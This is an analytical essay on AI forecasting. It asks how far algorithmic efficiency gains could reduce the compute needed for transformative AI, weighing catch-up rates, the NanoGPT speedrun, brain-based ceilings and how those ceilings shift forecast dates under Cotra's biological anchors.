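Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Scher's results mainly reflected two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. He said it was widely believed that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor algorithms, so later models could beat them with less compute without much new algorithmic progress. He suggested separate estimates for catching up with models like these and with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

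The two models are the first in the series for levels 25 and 45, where the compute needed falls fastest in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with far less estimated compute, and Scher agreed that algorithms had not improved by an order of magnitude in that week. A high rate of decline at one level can therefore come from a first model that used more compute than necessary, rather than from the level's difficulty.

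But the two models do not explain the high rates overall. When Scher removed both from the data, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Even without Grok 3, level 45 had a rate of about 3.5 OOM a year. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he thought the drop in the average was significant given that only two data points were removed.

His other main objection was that the results depended too much on choices that should not matter. The rate at a single level ranged from 1.15× to 10^16× a year, depending on which compute estimates Scher included. Scher replied that this was a reason to distrust the exact number, but that most of the estimates were still far above the 3× he had previously believed. Their disagreement turned out to be small. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted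 that a year later a model could score 65 with 20 times less training compute, and Shah predicted about 13 times less.

Both therefore expected catch-up progress well above 3× a year. Shah warned that benchmark scores would overstate it, because developers increasingly train for popular benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. Neither prediction implies that progress would be faster at a harder level than at an easier one.

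### Methods that assume equal progress at every level

Statistical estimates avoid some of the noise in Scher's lines, but they tend to assume away the effect that Alexander describes. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and relates a model's capability to its compute roughly as follows:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Suppose k is 10 and b rises by 10 points a year. The compute needed to reach 50 points then falls tenfold each year, and so does the compute needed to reach 100. Because k is fixed, the compute needed must fall at the same rate at every level.

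According to Epoch AI, the compute needed falls 6× a year in the main version of this analysis and 20× in a simpler regression, while tracking individual capability levels gives a central estimate of 10×, with values from 2× to 400×. The main estimate is uncertain largely because k is uncertain. Scher points out that it relies on only 12 models from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and results based on different model families range from 2× to 50×.

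The 2024 language study's estimate of 3× a year has a related weakness, because it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower. One of the study's authors called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's essay.

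So neither kind of estimate answers the question. Tracking each capability level separately could reveal an effect of difficulty, but there are too few AI models at each level to distinguish that effect from noise. The statistical models can use more of the data at once, but only by assuming that difficulty has no effect. Allowing k to change over time would help, but a rising k could still be an effect of scale, as with the Transformer and the LSTM.

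### Cheaper to train, cheaper to buy

Training compute has become a less complete measure of the compute a capability requires, because *reasoning models* write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which takes extra compute with every use. Scher compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better, and took about 11 times less compute to train. But it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, and Scher estimates that running the whole index cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model, or roughly 11 times as much.

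Part of the apparent fall in training compute comes from shifting compute from training to use. The fall is still progress for someone who mainly cares whether a developer can train such a model at all, which is why Scher left out running costs. It is less clearly progress for someone who wants to automate millions of tasks.

Reasoning training also helps some tasks much more than others. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10× in training efficiency on benchmarks such as GPQA (advanced science questions) and MATH (competition problems). These tests are hard, but they suit a method that rewards correct final answers. A hard task without checkable answers might gain little. An index that gives more weight to mathematics, science and software tool use will show rapid progress at the levels where those skills raise the score, even if other skills of similar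 difficulty have barely improved.

Scher notes that his index favours recent models in this way because it includes many newer benchmarks and agentic tasks. Hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023, so comparing an old model with a new one partly measures changes in developers' aims. Distillation also affects the comparison, because the usual compute estimate leaves out the training of the larger model. Distillation is easiest for capability levels well below the frontier, so it could make the compute needed appear to fall faster at those levels and partly hide any tendency for it to fall faster at harder ones.

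Prices give the strongest apparent support for faster progress at higher levels. MIRI cites Epoch AI estimates that the price of using language models fell by 9×, 40× and 900× a year at three capability levels. It also cites two studies that found faster falls at higher levels. In Scher's own data, the price per token fell by about 3× a year at level 5, 20× at level 20 and 970× at level 40, but the pattern reversed at higher levels, with falls of 30× at level 55 and 9× at level 65.

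The fastest declines, at levels 30 to 50, all began between September and December 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Companies could charge a lot for these models at first because nobody else offered anything comparable. A later fall in price may reflect competition, cheaper hardware or smaller profit margins as well as better algorithms. The price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs to answer a question. Scher cites a study by Gundlach and other researchers that did account for this and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by only 5× to 10× a year. When they also removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the decline was about 3× a year.

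*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this last figure with the eight-month halving time for pre-training and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year. The three halving times are close, at six to eight months. But the price study is about using finished models and the eight-month figure is about training them, so they don't confirm each other.

In an older example, price fell much faster than compute for the same target. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for ResNet-50-level accuracy fell tenfold in four years. In a public competition to reach the same accuracy, the cost of training fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The competitors made better use of their chips and benefited from cheaper cloud services and newer hardware, none of which would count as algorithmic progress in a model that tracks FLOP.

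### GPT-2 as a fixed target

If easy tasks run out of improvements, the effect should show up where people keep trying to reach the same result with less compute. The *NanoGPT speedrun* is a public competition of this kind. Contestants race to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text, all using the same eight chips. The model is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In April 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors since May 2024. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

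In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimated how much of this came from using fewer FLOP. By his estimate, almost all of it did, with better use of the chips adding only about 1.1×. The speedrun is therefore a fairly good record of compute requirements, at least since 2024. But the yearly rate depends on what one counts and when one starts:

| Measure | Total gain | Gain per year |
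|---|---|---|
| Training time in the speedrun, 2024–2026 | 31× | 6.5× |
| FLOP since 2019, with the data held constant | about 30× | 1.6× |
| FLOP since 2019, including better data and better use of it | about 300× | 2.2× |
| Training time since 2019 on the same hardware | 707× | 2.6× |

All four rates concern roughly the same easy target, and they differ by up to a factor of four. The first two reflect nearly the same total improvement, but one averages it over the 22 months in which people competed for the record, and the other over seven years, during most of which few people tried to reduce the compute such a small model needs. The 6.5× rate shows how quickly an easy target can improve once people focus on it, although Gundlach's 1.6× is close to AlexNet's 1.7×, which seems to support the idea that easy targets improve slowly.

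A larger version of GPT-2 is another case where price is a poor guide to the compute needed. Gundlach puts its original training cost at $43,000 to $50,000, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched it in 2024 for $672, about 70× less. But Karpathy still used about a third of the original FLOP. Hardware had become roughly ten times cheaper, and better use of the chips explains most of the rest. Much of the saving in FLOP came from a larger and better dataset, which let him avoid training repeatedly on the same text.

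The easiest gains in the speedrun seem to have come first. The first 20 records mostly applied techniques that others had already developed. METR attributes 6.7× of the total gain to such imported ideas, 3.0× to ideas that contestants adapted and only 1.6× to ideas they invented. One early record cut the time by 30%, mainly by switching to a new software library. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that a later 20% reduction, over three months, took many changes that each saved half a second to four seconds. At that rate, the gain would be about 2.4× a year, much less than the average of 6.5× a year for the whole competition.

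However, savings in seconds have to shrink as the run gets shorter. One second is 0.04% of a 45-minute run and more than 1% of the current record. A July note by METR (2026) found that the average proportional speedup per record had been steady since January 2025, and that the labour behind each record had stayed about the same. From interviews with two prolific contestants, METR estimated that another 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,400. At that pace, halving the training time again would take about 1,100 hours, or a little over half a working year for one person.

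This surprised METR, which had expected each improvement to take more effort than the last, as economists' models of research usually imply. The estimates of labour are very rough, and contestants may have had more help from AI tools in 2026 than in early 2025, which could hide that the remaining ideas are harder to find. METR also mentions speedups from automated research on nanochat, another small language-model project. If research is getting easier to do, progress could stay steady even as the problem slowly runs out of improvements. Still, progress shows no sign so far of stopping at this very low level of capability.

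The competition also has a harder track, with a model of about 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92. Gundlach found very similar gains on the two tracks, with slightly larger ones for the smaller model. The comparison favors the easier track, because contestants developed most of their techniques there and then transferred them to the harder one. The competition's founder has acknowledged that some of these techniques work only at a particular size. But if harder targets automatically allowed faster progress, one would still expect at least somewhat larger gains on the harder track.

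Gundlach guesses that the compute needed for training at this scale could fall by several more orders of magnitude before progress levels off, particularly if contestants may change the network's design more freely. The speedrun's fixed rules may prevent contestants from testing this. If he is right, a target that already needed little compute in 2019 still has more room for improvement than the 2 orders of magnitude that Cotra allowed for her least compute-intensive route to transformative AI.

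## How high could the ceiling be, and how can it be estimated?

The GPT-2 speedrun suggests that even a target that needs little compute may have room for more than 2 OOM of efficiency gains. Nobody can observe a ceiling directly, but researchers can narrow the range. Past gains set a minimum, the human brain suggests how much further efficiency could improve, and physics and information theory rule out the most extreme values.

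### Gains that researchers have already made

If better algorithms have cut a compute requirement 100-fold since 2020, a ceiling measured from 2020 must be at least 2 OOM. Progress of 3× a year for six years would cut the requirement about 730-fold, or nearly 2.9 OOM. Cotra allowed the Lifetime and Short horizon hypotheses 2 OOM each for the rest of the century. At 3× a year, progress would have reached that limit by early 2024.

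How strongly this counts against her depends on which rate of progress you accept. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three halving times of six to eight months, which would give gains of between 500× and 4,100× over six years. AlexNet's rate of 1.7× a year would give only 24×, and Whitfill's most sceptical reading of the language data would give about 2×. For the small GPT-2 target, the gain since 2019 is about 300× if better data counts, which is above the line, and 30× if it doesn't, which is below it.

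Cotra's ceilings covered better network designs and learning algorithms, but Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better data. A modeller who also counts data gains needs a higher ceiling, even if Cotra was right about algorithms.

The gains were also measured only for particular sizes of training run and particular tasks. The Chinchilla recipe reduces the compute needed by a factor of 18 at 10^24 FLOP, but saves almost nothing at 10^19. It might save even more at the 10^28 FLOP of the Lifetime hypothesis, but nobody has trained a model that large with 2020 methods for comparison. The tasks were text prediction and benchmarks, and nobody knows how much of a gain on those would carry over to a transformative model.

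If the full 730× did carry over, the Lifetime requirement would be about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The largest training runs that Mohri and colleagues cite already used more than 30 times that, but none has had an effect like that of the industrial revolution. The effects may need more time to appear. If not, either the gain carries over only in part or 10^28 FLOP was too low to begin with, and only the second explanation is compatible with a ceiling well above 2 OOM.

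The test is more informative for the Short horizon hypothesis because language models also learn from quick feedback, so their efficiency gains are the closest available evidence. A ceiling of 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) looks too low here unless progress has been far slower than 3× a year.

### The brain as an existence proof

If Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second is right, a person learns to do skilled work with about 10^24 FLOP. So there is at least one way to learn human skills with that much computation. If training a transformative model with present methods takes far more, there is room for improvement, at least in principle.

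Forethought bases its estimate of 12 OOM on this comparison. Writing in March 2025, it assumed that the compute gap between GPT-4 and a future GPT-6 would match the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which put GPT-6's training at 10^29 FLOP, compared with 10^24 for human learning. If each of the model's computations is as useful as one of the brain's, its training is 5 OOM less efficient than human learning. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 OOM for improvements on the brain itself, for a total of 9 to 15 OOM, with a midpoint of 12.

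The 5 OOM figure depends heavily on the starting system. Davidson and Houlden, the source for the second part of Forethought's estimate, start from the first AI system that can fully automate AI research. They assume that training it takes 10^28 FLOP, so the gap to human learning is 4 OOM. They widen this to 2 to 6 OOM because both the training compute and the brain's compute are uncertain. Adding the same 4 to 10 OOM gives a total of 6 to 16 OOM.

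Neither range can directly replace the ceilings in Cotra's table, because she counted from 2020 and these ranges start from later systems. In one variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden start with the AI of 2025 and add 3 OOM for progress made on the way to full automation. Progress from 2020 to 2025 would add another 2.5 OOM at 0.5 OOM a year, the rate they take from Epoch AI. On these assumptions, the system that takes 10^28 FLOP when it first appears would have taken about 3 × 10^33 with 2020 methods, which is also Cotra's median for the Genome hypothesis. The gap between that figure and human learning is 9.5 OOM, more than three times the improvement she allowed for Genome.

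There are several objections to this argument. Cotra thought a transformative model would need ten times as much computation per second as a brain, which would raise the minimum to 10^25 FLOP and lower every estimate by 1 OOM. A brain-like algorithm might also run badly on the chips people actually build.

A more serious objection is that a child's brain starts with a structure and learning rules supplied by evolution, and the 10^24 FLOP figure leaves out the search that found them. But Davidson and Houlden estimate that the genome could contribute at most about a billion bits, or roughly 125 megabytes. Once engineers had the right 125 megabytes, they would not have to repeat the search. Finding them may be extremely hard, but that is a much stronger reason to expect slow progress than to set a low ceiling.

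### What could be better than a brain

Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 OOM beyond the brain is a sum of separate guesses:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Enough training data for a network of the brain's size | 10× to 100,000× |
| More of the training time spent on relevant material | 3× to 10× |
| Better-quality material | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
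| Combining and extending what makes some people more able than others | 3× to 10× |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3× to 30× |
| Better coordination between copies of a system | 3× to 10× |

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals between its parts and synapses that each adjust only to what happens nearby. An artificial network can adjust all its parameters at once to reduce a single error. For differences between people, one rough estimate is that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning is worth 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would correspond to a factor of ten.

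Counting 3× as half an OOM, the low ends add up to 4 OOM and the high ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlap, so they cut it to 10. The first three rows clearly overlap. A student who spends three times as many hours on relevant material also gets more data, so some of the gain is counted twice.

The first row has the widest range, and its basis is doubtful. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, at one a second. If synapses are treated as parameters, this is far too little data by the Chinchilla recipe, which calls for about 20 data points per parameter. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Davidson and Houlden that a better balance between parameters and data could match the brain's performance with 4.5 OOM less compute.

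That would be about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, thousands of times less than GPT-3's training took. By the same recipe, this is enough compute to train a network of roughly 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Researchers have trained many language models of that size, and none comes close to a human expert. A formula fitted to language models seems to describe the brain poorly, because the brain learns much more from each data point. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's ideal balance could be completely different. Without this row, their total would range from 3 to 9 OOM before any reduction for overlap.

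They also give a historical reason for scepticism. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 2 OOM in three years, but did not find much larger gains over any period. But Davidson points out in the discussion of his paper with Houlden that 10 OOM is comparable to the total improvement in computing hardware. That improvement took many decades.

Another objection is that the ranges have hardly any basis. One reader asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3× to 30×, and not 300× or 3 million times. Davidson agreed that this row was "especially ungrounded". He had asked various people to guess the sizes of the gains and had others review the results, and he thought a week of further research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially. He conceded that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in his model. With so little behind it,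 the guess could be too low as easily as too high.

Davidson and Houlden cite a much lower figure from Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that AI improving its own software could sustain rapid progress for more than one order of magnitude (OOM). Their claim is about how long rapid progress would last, not about the ceiling. Progress could stall after 1 OOM because experiments need more compute, even if the best possible algorithm were 10 OOM away.

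### Less compute or more capability?

In a footnote, Davidson and Houlden distinguish two kinds of efficiency improvement, and this distinction matters more for timeline models than any single row of the table. Efficiency improves "upwards" when the same compute trains a more capable system, and "downwards" when less compute trains an equally capable one. Their estimate is for upward improvement. They think the downward limit could be much closer, since nobody could train a human-level system with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.

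Timeline models of Cotra's kind need the downward limit, because they ask how little compute could be enough for a fixed level of capability. Applying the 4 to 10 OOM downwards from human learning shows the difference:

- With 4 OOM, the requirement would be 10^20 FLOP, or about 28 hours of brain activity.
- With 10 OOM, it would be 10^14 FLOP, or a tenth of a second of brain activity.

The second is absurd for any system that has to learn an expert's knowledge from data. The first is hard to believe. Some of the listed gains would certainly help a fixed target, since removing irrelevant training data reduces the computation needed, but if they all multiplied together, too little computation would be left to learn the required material.

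A developer can give a system knowledge without training it, which complicates any estimate of the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden mention that, in the limit, AI could write knowledge directly into a program. In the extreme case, copying a finished model takes almost no training compute. A ceiling is meaningful only if it also covers the work of producing the knowledge.

For a timeline model, the gap between present training and human learning is the firmer part of both estimates. Forethought's 12 OOM would be a reasonable guess at how much software improvements could increase the power of a fixed stock of chips. A limit closer to 5 OOM, with perhaps a little more for better teaching, is easier to defend for how far the requirement for transformative AI could fall from a starting point of 10^29 FLOP.

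### Limits from physics and information

Forethought bases its estimate for chips on a physical limit, but not its estimate for software, even though the paper's title refers to physical limits. Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase a bit of information, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumes roughly ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 OOM of improvement, and possibly more if engineers can build computers that avoid erasing information.

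Landauer's limit constrains how cheap a FLOP could become, but not how many FLOP a training run needs. Cotra's model already accounts for cheaper hardware by increasing how much compute a developer can buy. Adding the 6.5 orders of magnitude from Landauer's limit to the algorithmic ceiling would therefore count the same gain twice.

The amount of information a network must store sets only a loose lower limit on the operations needed to train it. Setting each of 10^14 connection strengths once takes at least 10^14 operations. That minimum would leave 14 OOM of room for efficiency gains under the Lifetime hypothesis and 27 under Evolution, and a smaller network could need even fewer operations. The true minimum is surely much higher, because finding the right values requires comparing many alternatives, but nobody has proved how much higher.

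*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a different reason for expecting a ceiling. The running time of many standard algorithms already grows as slowly with input size as is possible, so software progress as a whole probably has an upper limit too. This inference is sound, but it only supports the existence of a ceiling for AI training and doesn't give an estimate of how high it is.

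### Ceilings in other forecasting models

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model estimates how much compute it would take to train a system whose scientific writing human judges could not reliably tell from an expert's. For each simulated future, it draws an efficiency ceiling from a distribution based on a poll of Epoch AI's own researchers. The distribution has a median of about 5.2 OOM, counted from about 2023, and its middle 80% runs from 2.2 to 12 OOM.

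The model samples the ceiling independently of the compute requirement, so a simulated future in which training takes 10^35 FLOP is no more likely to have a high ceiling than one in which it takes 10^28. Epoch AI did adjust the rate of algorithmic progress for the type of task. Its median assumption was that progress towards transformative models would be about two-thirds as fast as in computer vision.

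However, this model links the possible savings to the requirement in another way. Epoch AI treats its estimate of the requirement as a soft upper bound, because somebody may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than training a huge model to imitate people. To allow for this, it shrinks the distance in orders of magnitude between each estimate and 10^25 FLOP to five-sevenths, so a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30 and one of 10^39 becomes 10^35. Each extra OOM of requirement therefore increases the reduction by 0.29 OOM, close to the slope of 0.23 in Cotra's ceilings. Epoch AI applies this adjustment to the starting point, not the ceiling, but the reasoning is similar, in that a very high estimate probably overlooks a more efficient method.

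*GATE*, which Epoch AI also maintains, has a single maximum for software efficiency. The documentation measures it from 2025, and users can enter their own value. The model treats tasks that need more effective compute as more complex, but better software multiplies the effective compute available for all of them by the same factor, so any limit on software is the same for easy and hard tasks. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model has the same structure. His best guess was that training AI for all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it for the easiest fifth of them, and an algorithmic gain cuts the physical compute needed for both by the same factor.

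*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) no longer uses the brain to set its compute requirement. It extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, then guesses what length would correspond to fully automated coding. Its last stage levels off at "the limits of intelligence". Because the model uses a single requirement based on a trend, the question of how ceilings should differ between rival requirements does not arise. The ceiling still matters because, in most of its simulations, most of the progress towards human-level AI comes from software.

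Of these models, only Cotra's makes the ceiling itself depend on the compute requirement. The other models' lack of this dependence is weak evidence against hers, because a single multiplier for software is convenient and none of them includes evidence that the room for improvement is equal across tasks.

The same number can also act very differently from model to model. In *GATE*, software growth is multiplied by the share of the room that remains:

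(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

*GATE* slows progress as the logarithm of the efficiency gain approaches its ceiling. If the ceiling is 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) and researchers have gained 3, progress runs at half the speed it would otherwise have. Davidson and Houlden reduce the returns to research in the same way, until they reach zero at the ceiling. The Direct Approach model slows progress only when the gain itself, rather than its logarithm, gets close to the limit. With 3 of 6 OOM gained, progress in that model is still practically at full speed, and it slows noticeably only in the last OOM. A 6-OOM ceiling therefore slows progress much earlier in *GATE* than in the Direct Approach.

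Davidson and Houlden say their assumption that progress slows gradually could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall steeply far from the limit if further gains need enormous experiments, or stay high until the last order of magnitude. When borrowing a ceiling from another model, it helps to check how progress slows near the ceiling in that model.

### Three rules for Cotra's hypotheses

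There are three simple ways to assign ceilings to Cotra's six hypotheses. The first gives them all the same factor, as the Direct Approach does on average. The second adds a fraction of an OOM of room for each extra OOM of compute required, as Cotra did. The third assumes that the best possible method needs the same compute under every hypothesis, and estimates based on the brain suggest 10^24 FLOP. The table gives the room under each rule, with the lowest possible requirement in brackets. The same-factor column uses 5 OOM, about the Direct Approach median.

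| Hypothesis | Requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Same factor | Room rises with requirement | Common floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5 OOM (10^23) | 2 OOM (10^26) | 4 OOM (10^24) |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 5 OOM (10^26) | 2 OOM (10^29) | 7 OOM (10^24) |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 5 OOM (3 × 10^28) | 3 OOM (3 × 10^30) | 9.5 OOM (10^24) |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 5 OOM (3 × 10^29) | 3 OOM (3 × 10^31) | 10.5 OOM (10^24) |
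| Long horizon | 10^38 | 5 OOM (10^33) | 4 OOM (10^34) | 14 OOM (10^24) |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 5 OOM (10^36) | 5 OOM (10^36) | 17 OOM (10^24) |

The same-factor rule assumes that waste is spread evenly. That would be right if future gains came mostly from general improvements, such as better optimisers, that save the same share of compute in every run. The rule also assumes that a higher requirement reflects real difficulty that better methods could never remove. With a ceiling of 5 OOM, the Evolution requirement could never fall below 10^36 FLOP, a trillion times the compute used in a human lifetime. The Lifetime requirement could fall to a tenth of the compute used in a human lifetime, which is possible but goes beyond what the brain demonstrates.

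Cotra's rule treats most of the extra compute under the more demanding hypotheses as unavoidable. That is a sensible middle position in principle, but her numbers are hard to reconcile with how little compute human learning takes. Her minimum requirement is 100 times that amount even under the Lifetime hypothesis, and ten billion times under Long horizon. These minimums are much too high as limits on all possible methods, but they are easier to defend as guesses about what gradual refinement could achieve by 2100.

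The common floor assumes the opposite, that whatever makes a hypothesis require so much compute can eventually be avoided. For this to hold, the brain estimate must be roughly right, and a machine must be able to learn as much per computation as the brain does. The floor also has to include discoveries that change the whole approach to training, since small refinements wouldn't lead from rerunning evolution to teaching a single brain. If these assumptions hold, the requirement could still fall below 10^24 FLOP, because a machine might learn more efficiently than a person. The column then shows the minimum room for progress under each hypothesis.

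For a forecaster who is unsure which rule is right, it makes more sense to give each rule a probability and run the forecast under both than to average them. For Evolution, the average of 5 and 17 OOM is 11, which gives a requirement of 10^30 FLOP, but that isn't the minimum under either rule.

### Does a new approach use up the ceiling or replace it?

The three columns partly measure different things. Cotra's ceiling covers incremental progress within an approach, while the common floor covers every method that anyone could ever find. A new approach to training would count as progress toward a ceiling based on the common floor, but a ceiling like Cotra's would no longer apply.

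Suppose that the Long horizon hypothesis is true, so training would take 10^38 FLOP with 2020 methods, and that somebody then discovers an approach that needs only 10^30. The discovery would use 8 of the 14 OOM between 2020 methods and the common floor, leaving 6, but Cotra's 4-OOM ceiling would have ruled it out. It would make sense to replace that ceiling with one for the new approach, counted from the year of its discovery. The new ceiling could be high or low, because refining the old approach gives little evidence of how inefficient the first version of the new one is.

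A ceiling for Transformers trained on text could be correct for that class of methods, but a method that learns in some other way could still pass it. Counting sort is a precedent, since it beats a proven limit that applies only to algorithms that sort by comparing items.

A forecast can use either a narrow or a wide ceiling if the rest of the model is consistent with that choice. With a narrow ceiling, the modeller needs to separately estimate the probability that a new approach arrives and guess how much compute it would require. With a wide ceiling, the modeller needs to decide how quickly algorithms could improve towards it, and a smooth yearly rate may poorly describe progress that depends on a few large discoveries. Adding a separate chance of a breakthrough to a wide ceiling counts the same discovery twice.

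Davidson and Houlden leave out of their model both radical paradigm changes and the possibility that the present approach soon stops yielding gains, and they warn that it therefore underestimates both extremes. Yet their range for the limits, 6 to 16 OOM, includes fundamentally better learning algorithms, which could well be such a paradigm change. The range therefore doesn't clearly separate improving an approach from replacing it, and a modeller who adopts it has to draw that boundary first.

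## How much does the ceiling change the forecast date?

A ceiling delays a forecast only if algorithms use up their room for improvement before anyone can afford the training run. Four numbers are enough for a rough calculation, all in OOM:

- D is the starting gap between the compute requirement and the most compute that anyone can afford.
- g is the yearly growth of affordable compute.
- s is the yearly gain from better algorithms.
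- m is the room for improvement.

### The crossing date

While algorithms are still improving, the gap shrinks by g + s each year, so it closes after

D / (g + s) years

By then, algorithms have gained s × D/(g + s). If that is more than m, they run out of room early, and growth in compute has to close the rest of the gap alone. The crossing then comes after

(D − m) / g years

The correct date is always the later of the two. Once the ceiling determines the date, s drops out of the formula, so the date no longer depends on how quickly algorithms reached their limit.

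One more OOM of room then saves 1/g years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 3.6× a year, or 0.56 OOM, so an extra OOM saves about 1.8 years. Newer data suggest a similar pace, although they measure data-centre capacity rather than the size of training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year.

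Cotra expected much slower growth in compute in the long run. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's assumptions: the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and spending eventually grows only as fast as the largest economy, at about 3% a year. Together these give growth of about 0.13 OOM a year. At that rate, raising the ceiling by one OOM brings the forecast date forward by more than seven years.

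### The Long horizon hypothesis as an example

Cotra's median requirement for the Long horizon hypothesis is 10^38 FLOP, and GPT-3 took about 10^23 in 2020, so D is 15. If affordable compute grows 3.6× a year, the crossing comes after:

| Algorithmic progress | No ceiling | 4 OOM of room | 2 OOM of room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every two years | 21 years | 21 years | 23 years |
| 3× a year | 14.5 years | 20 years | 23 years |
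| 16× a year | 8.5 years | 20 years | 23 years |

The top row uses Cotra's halving time. Algorithms gain only 3.2 OOM in 21 years, so her 4-OOM ceiling has no effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that are close to 3× a year. At that rate, algorithms would gain 6.9 OOM by the crossing if there were no ceiling. With the 4-OOM ceiling, they stop improving after a little over eight years, and the crossing comes five years later. At 16× a year, the median rate in MIRI's disputed data on catch-up progress, algorithms reach the ceiling in just over three years, and the crossing date is the same as at 3×.

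The ceiling matters more when measured progress is faster. Replacing Cotra's rate with 3× a year brings the crossing forward by almost seven years if there is no ceiling, but keeping her 4-OOM ceiling cuts that to about a year and a half, a reduction of nearly four-fifths.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes that one of six rival hypotheses is true and that compute keeps growing at the same pace for decades. After 20 years of 3.6× annual growth, someone would have to pay for a training run of about 10^34 FLOP, a hundred billion times the size of GPT-3's.

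The formula also assumes that algorithms improve at full speed until they suddenly stop. In *GATE*, the yearly gain shrinks in proportion to the room left below the ceiling. If the gain starts at 3× a year, a 4-OOM ceiling puts the crossing at 20.4 years, hardly later than with a sudden stop. The gradual slowdown matters more for an 8-OOM ceiling, which would have no effect with a sudden stop but now moves the crossing from 14.5 years to 17.6. Even a 12-OOM ceiling delays the crossing by about two years.

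### Which hypotheses lose the most time

The same calculation for all six hypotheses, with compute growing 3.6× a year and algorithms improving 3× a year, gives these crossing times:

| Hypothesis | Gap in 2020 | Algorithmic gain needed | No ceiling | Cotra's ceiling | 5 OOM for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 OOM | 2.3 OOM | 4.8 years | 5.4 years | 4.8 years |
| Short horizon | 8 OOM | 3.7 OOM | 7.7 years | 10.8 years | 7.7 years |
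| Genome | 10.5 OOM | 4.8 OOM | 10.2 years | 13.5 years | 10.2 years |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 OOM | 5.3 OOM | 11.1 years | 15.3 years | 11.7 years |
| Long horizon | 15 OOM | 6.9 OOM | 14.5 years | 19.8 years | 18.0 years |
| Evolution | 18 OOM | 8.3 OOM | 17.4 years | 23.4 years | 23.4 years |

At these rates, algorithmic progress has to close 46% of any gap, so a larger gap requires more room for progress before the ceiling. Cotra did give the hypotheses that require more compute more room, but not enough to offset their larger gaps, so the delay grows from about half a year for Lifetime to six years for Evolution. If every hypothesis's compute requirement could eventually fall to 10^24 FLOP, as under the common-floor rule, none would reach its ceiling before the crossing, and the dates would be those in the "no ceiling" column.

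With Cotra's halving times and the same growth in compute, none of the six would reach its ceiling either. Her ceilings were too high to limit the slow progress she expected, which helps explain why she thought they mattered less than the rate of progress.

Long delays for the hypotheses that require the most compute don't necessarily move the median forecast much. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates. That anchor is closest to Medium horizon, where Cotra's ceiling delays the forecast by about four years. The ceilings for Long horizon and Evolution mainly affect how much probability the forecast gives to late dates.

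### When compute growth slows

The ceiling matters much more if compute grows more slowly. John Crox, who wrote *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, thinks the present pace can last only until about 2030, because the data centres needed after that would cost each company hundreds of billions of dollars. Compute growth also slows in Davidson's original model, which caps the share of chips that can go to training. After about 2029, physical training compute in that model grows by only about 25% a year. At that pace, raising the ceiling enough to allow one more OOM of efficiency gains has the same effect as ten years of compute growth.

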